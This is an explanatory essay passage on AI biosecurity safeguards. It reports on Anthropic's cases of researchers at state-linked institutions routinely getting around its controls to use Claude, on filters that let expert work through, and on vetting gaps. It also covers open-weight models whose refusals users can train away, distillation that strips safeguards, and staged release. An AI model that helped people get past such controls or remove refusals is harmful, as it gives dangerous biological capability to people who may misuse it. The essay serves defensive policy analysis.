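Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that significant dual-use research is going on at institutions linked to worrying governments, and that people there routinely get around its controls to use Claude. It does not take them as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats." That seems right, as far as outsiders can tell. The cases can't show uplift, because nobody knows how the scientists would have done without Claude. They are also the most notable examples, not typical ones. In 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions that worry it, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

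The cases are better evidence about safeguards. In one, the filters on Anthropic's stronger models left a researcher with only its weakest ones, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. In three others, the filters let nearly all the work through, largely because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not for assessing trained scientists' work with new molecules. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone can't both permit the benefits and prevent the harm, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

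The same cases expose a weakness in vetting, since the people involved were working scientists and would probably have passed a check of their qualifications. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. An honest applicant from such a laboratory could pass any test of sincerity. Vetting therefore has to examine the institution as well as the person, and monitoring has to continue after access begins, both of which Anthropic asks for.

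*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) discusses the five cases alongside growing calls for the government to review new models. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for severe national security risks. But a review before release would not have uncovered any of the five cases, which were found by monitoring how people used models already on sale. The cases support a duty to monitor and report misuse at least as strongly as a duty to test.

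### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. Researchers can then study and adapt it freely, and control over the technology is less concentrated in a few companies. But the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, enforce filters or withdraw it, and users can train it to stop refusing requests.

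Of the four responses, only delaying or withholding release still works for an open-weight model. Anthropic launched Fable with too many blocks and relaxed them two months later, and it could have tightened them again if that had gone badly. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse that decision.

Models with downloadable weights also have weaker safeguards to begin with. In BioTIER, the strictest of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, and none of the others reached 40%.

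Downloadable models have been less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the danger for now. James Zhang cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. If that held for biology, a downloadable equivalent of Fable 5 would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. Filters on closed models would then allow time to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening, but would not keep the ability out of reach for long.

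Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may shorten the lag. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on a huge scale without permission. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the copied answers were about biology, and it did not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

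OpenAI provides the clearest published example of testing a model before releasing its weights. In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss-120b, it tested how the model would perform if someone tampered with it. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and that other downloadable models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and released the model.

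Comparing the model with others that people can already download is reasonable, but each more capable model that becomes downloadable raises the baseline for the next. Small increases in risk can therefore add up, and nobody can undo them once developers have published the weights.

Proposals for testing downloadable models before release don't yet establish when a developer should withhold the weights. Zhang considers specifying the attacker in advance most urgent for these models, because a developer that tested against too weak an attacker can't correct the mistake after release. But specifying the attacker doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to release the weights.

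Marshall and colleagues suggest keeping the most dangerous material out of the training data. Users can remove a model's refusals, but doing so wouldn't give them knowledge the model never had. They can try to add that knowledge through further training, though, so this safeguard would make misuse harder without ruling it out.

Both approaches are limited by what tests can show. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A company can manage that uncertainty after releasing a closed model by adding filters and monitoring what happens, but with a downloadable model it has to weigh the uncertainty when deciding whether to release it. According to Zhang, British and American government bodies have both recognized that restricting the release of weights is one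 of the strongest safeguards, but neither has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

Staged release, which Zhang leaves for later work, might reduce the problem. A developer could offer a model through its own service for some months, with filters and monitoring, and publish the weights only if it found nothing alarming. It would then have evidence from real use before making an irreversible decision. But it would learn little about the most careful attackers, who could wait until the weights were published.
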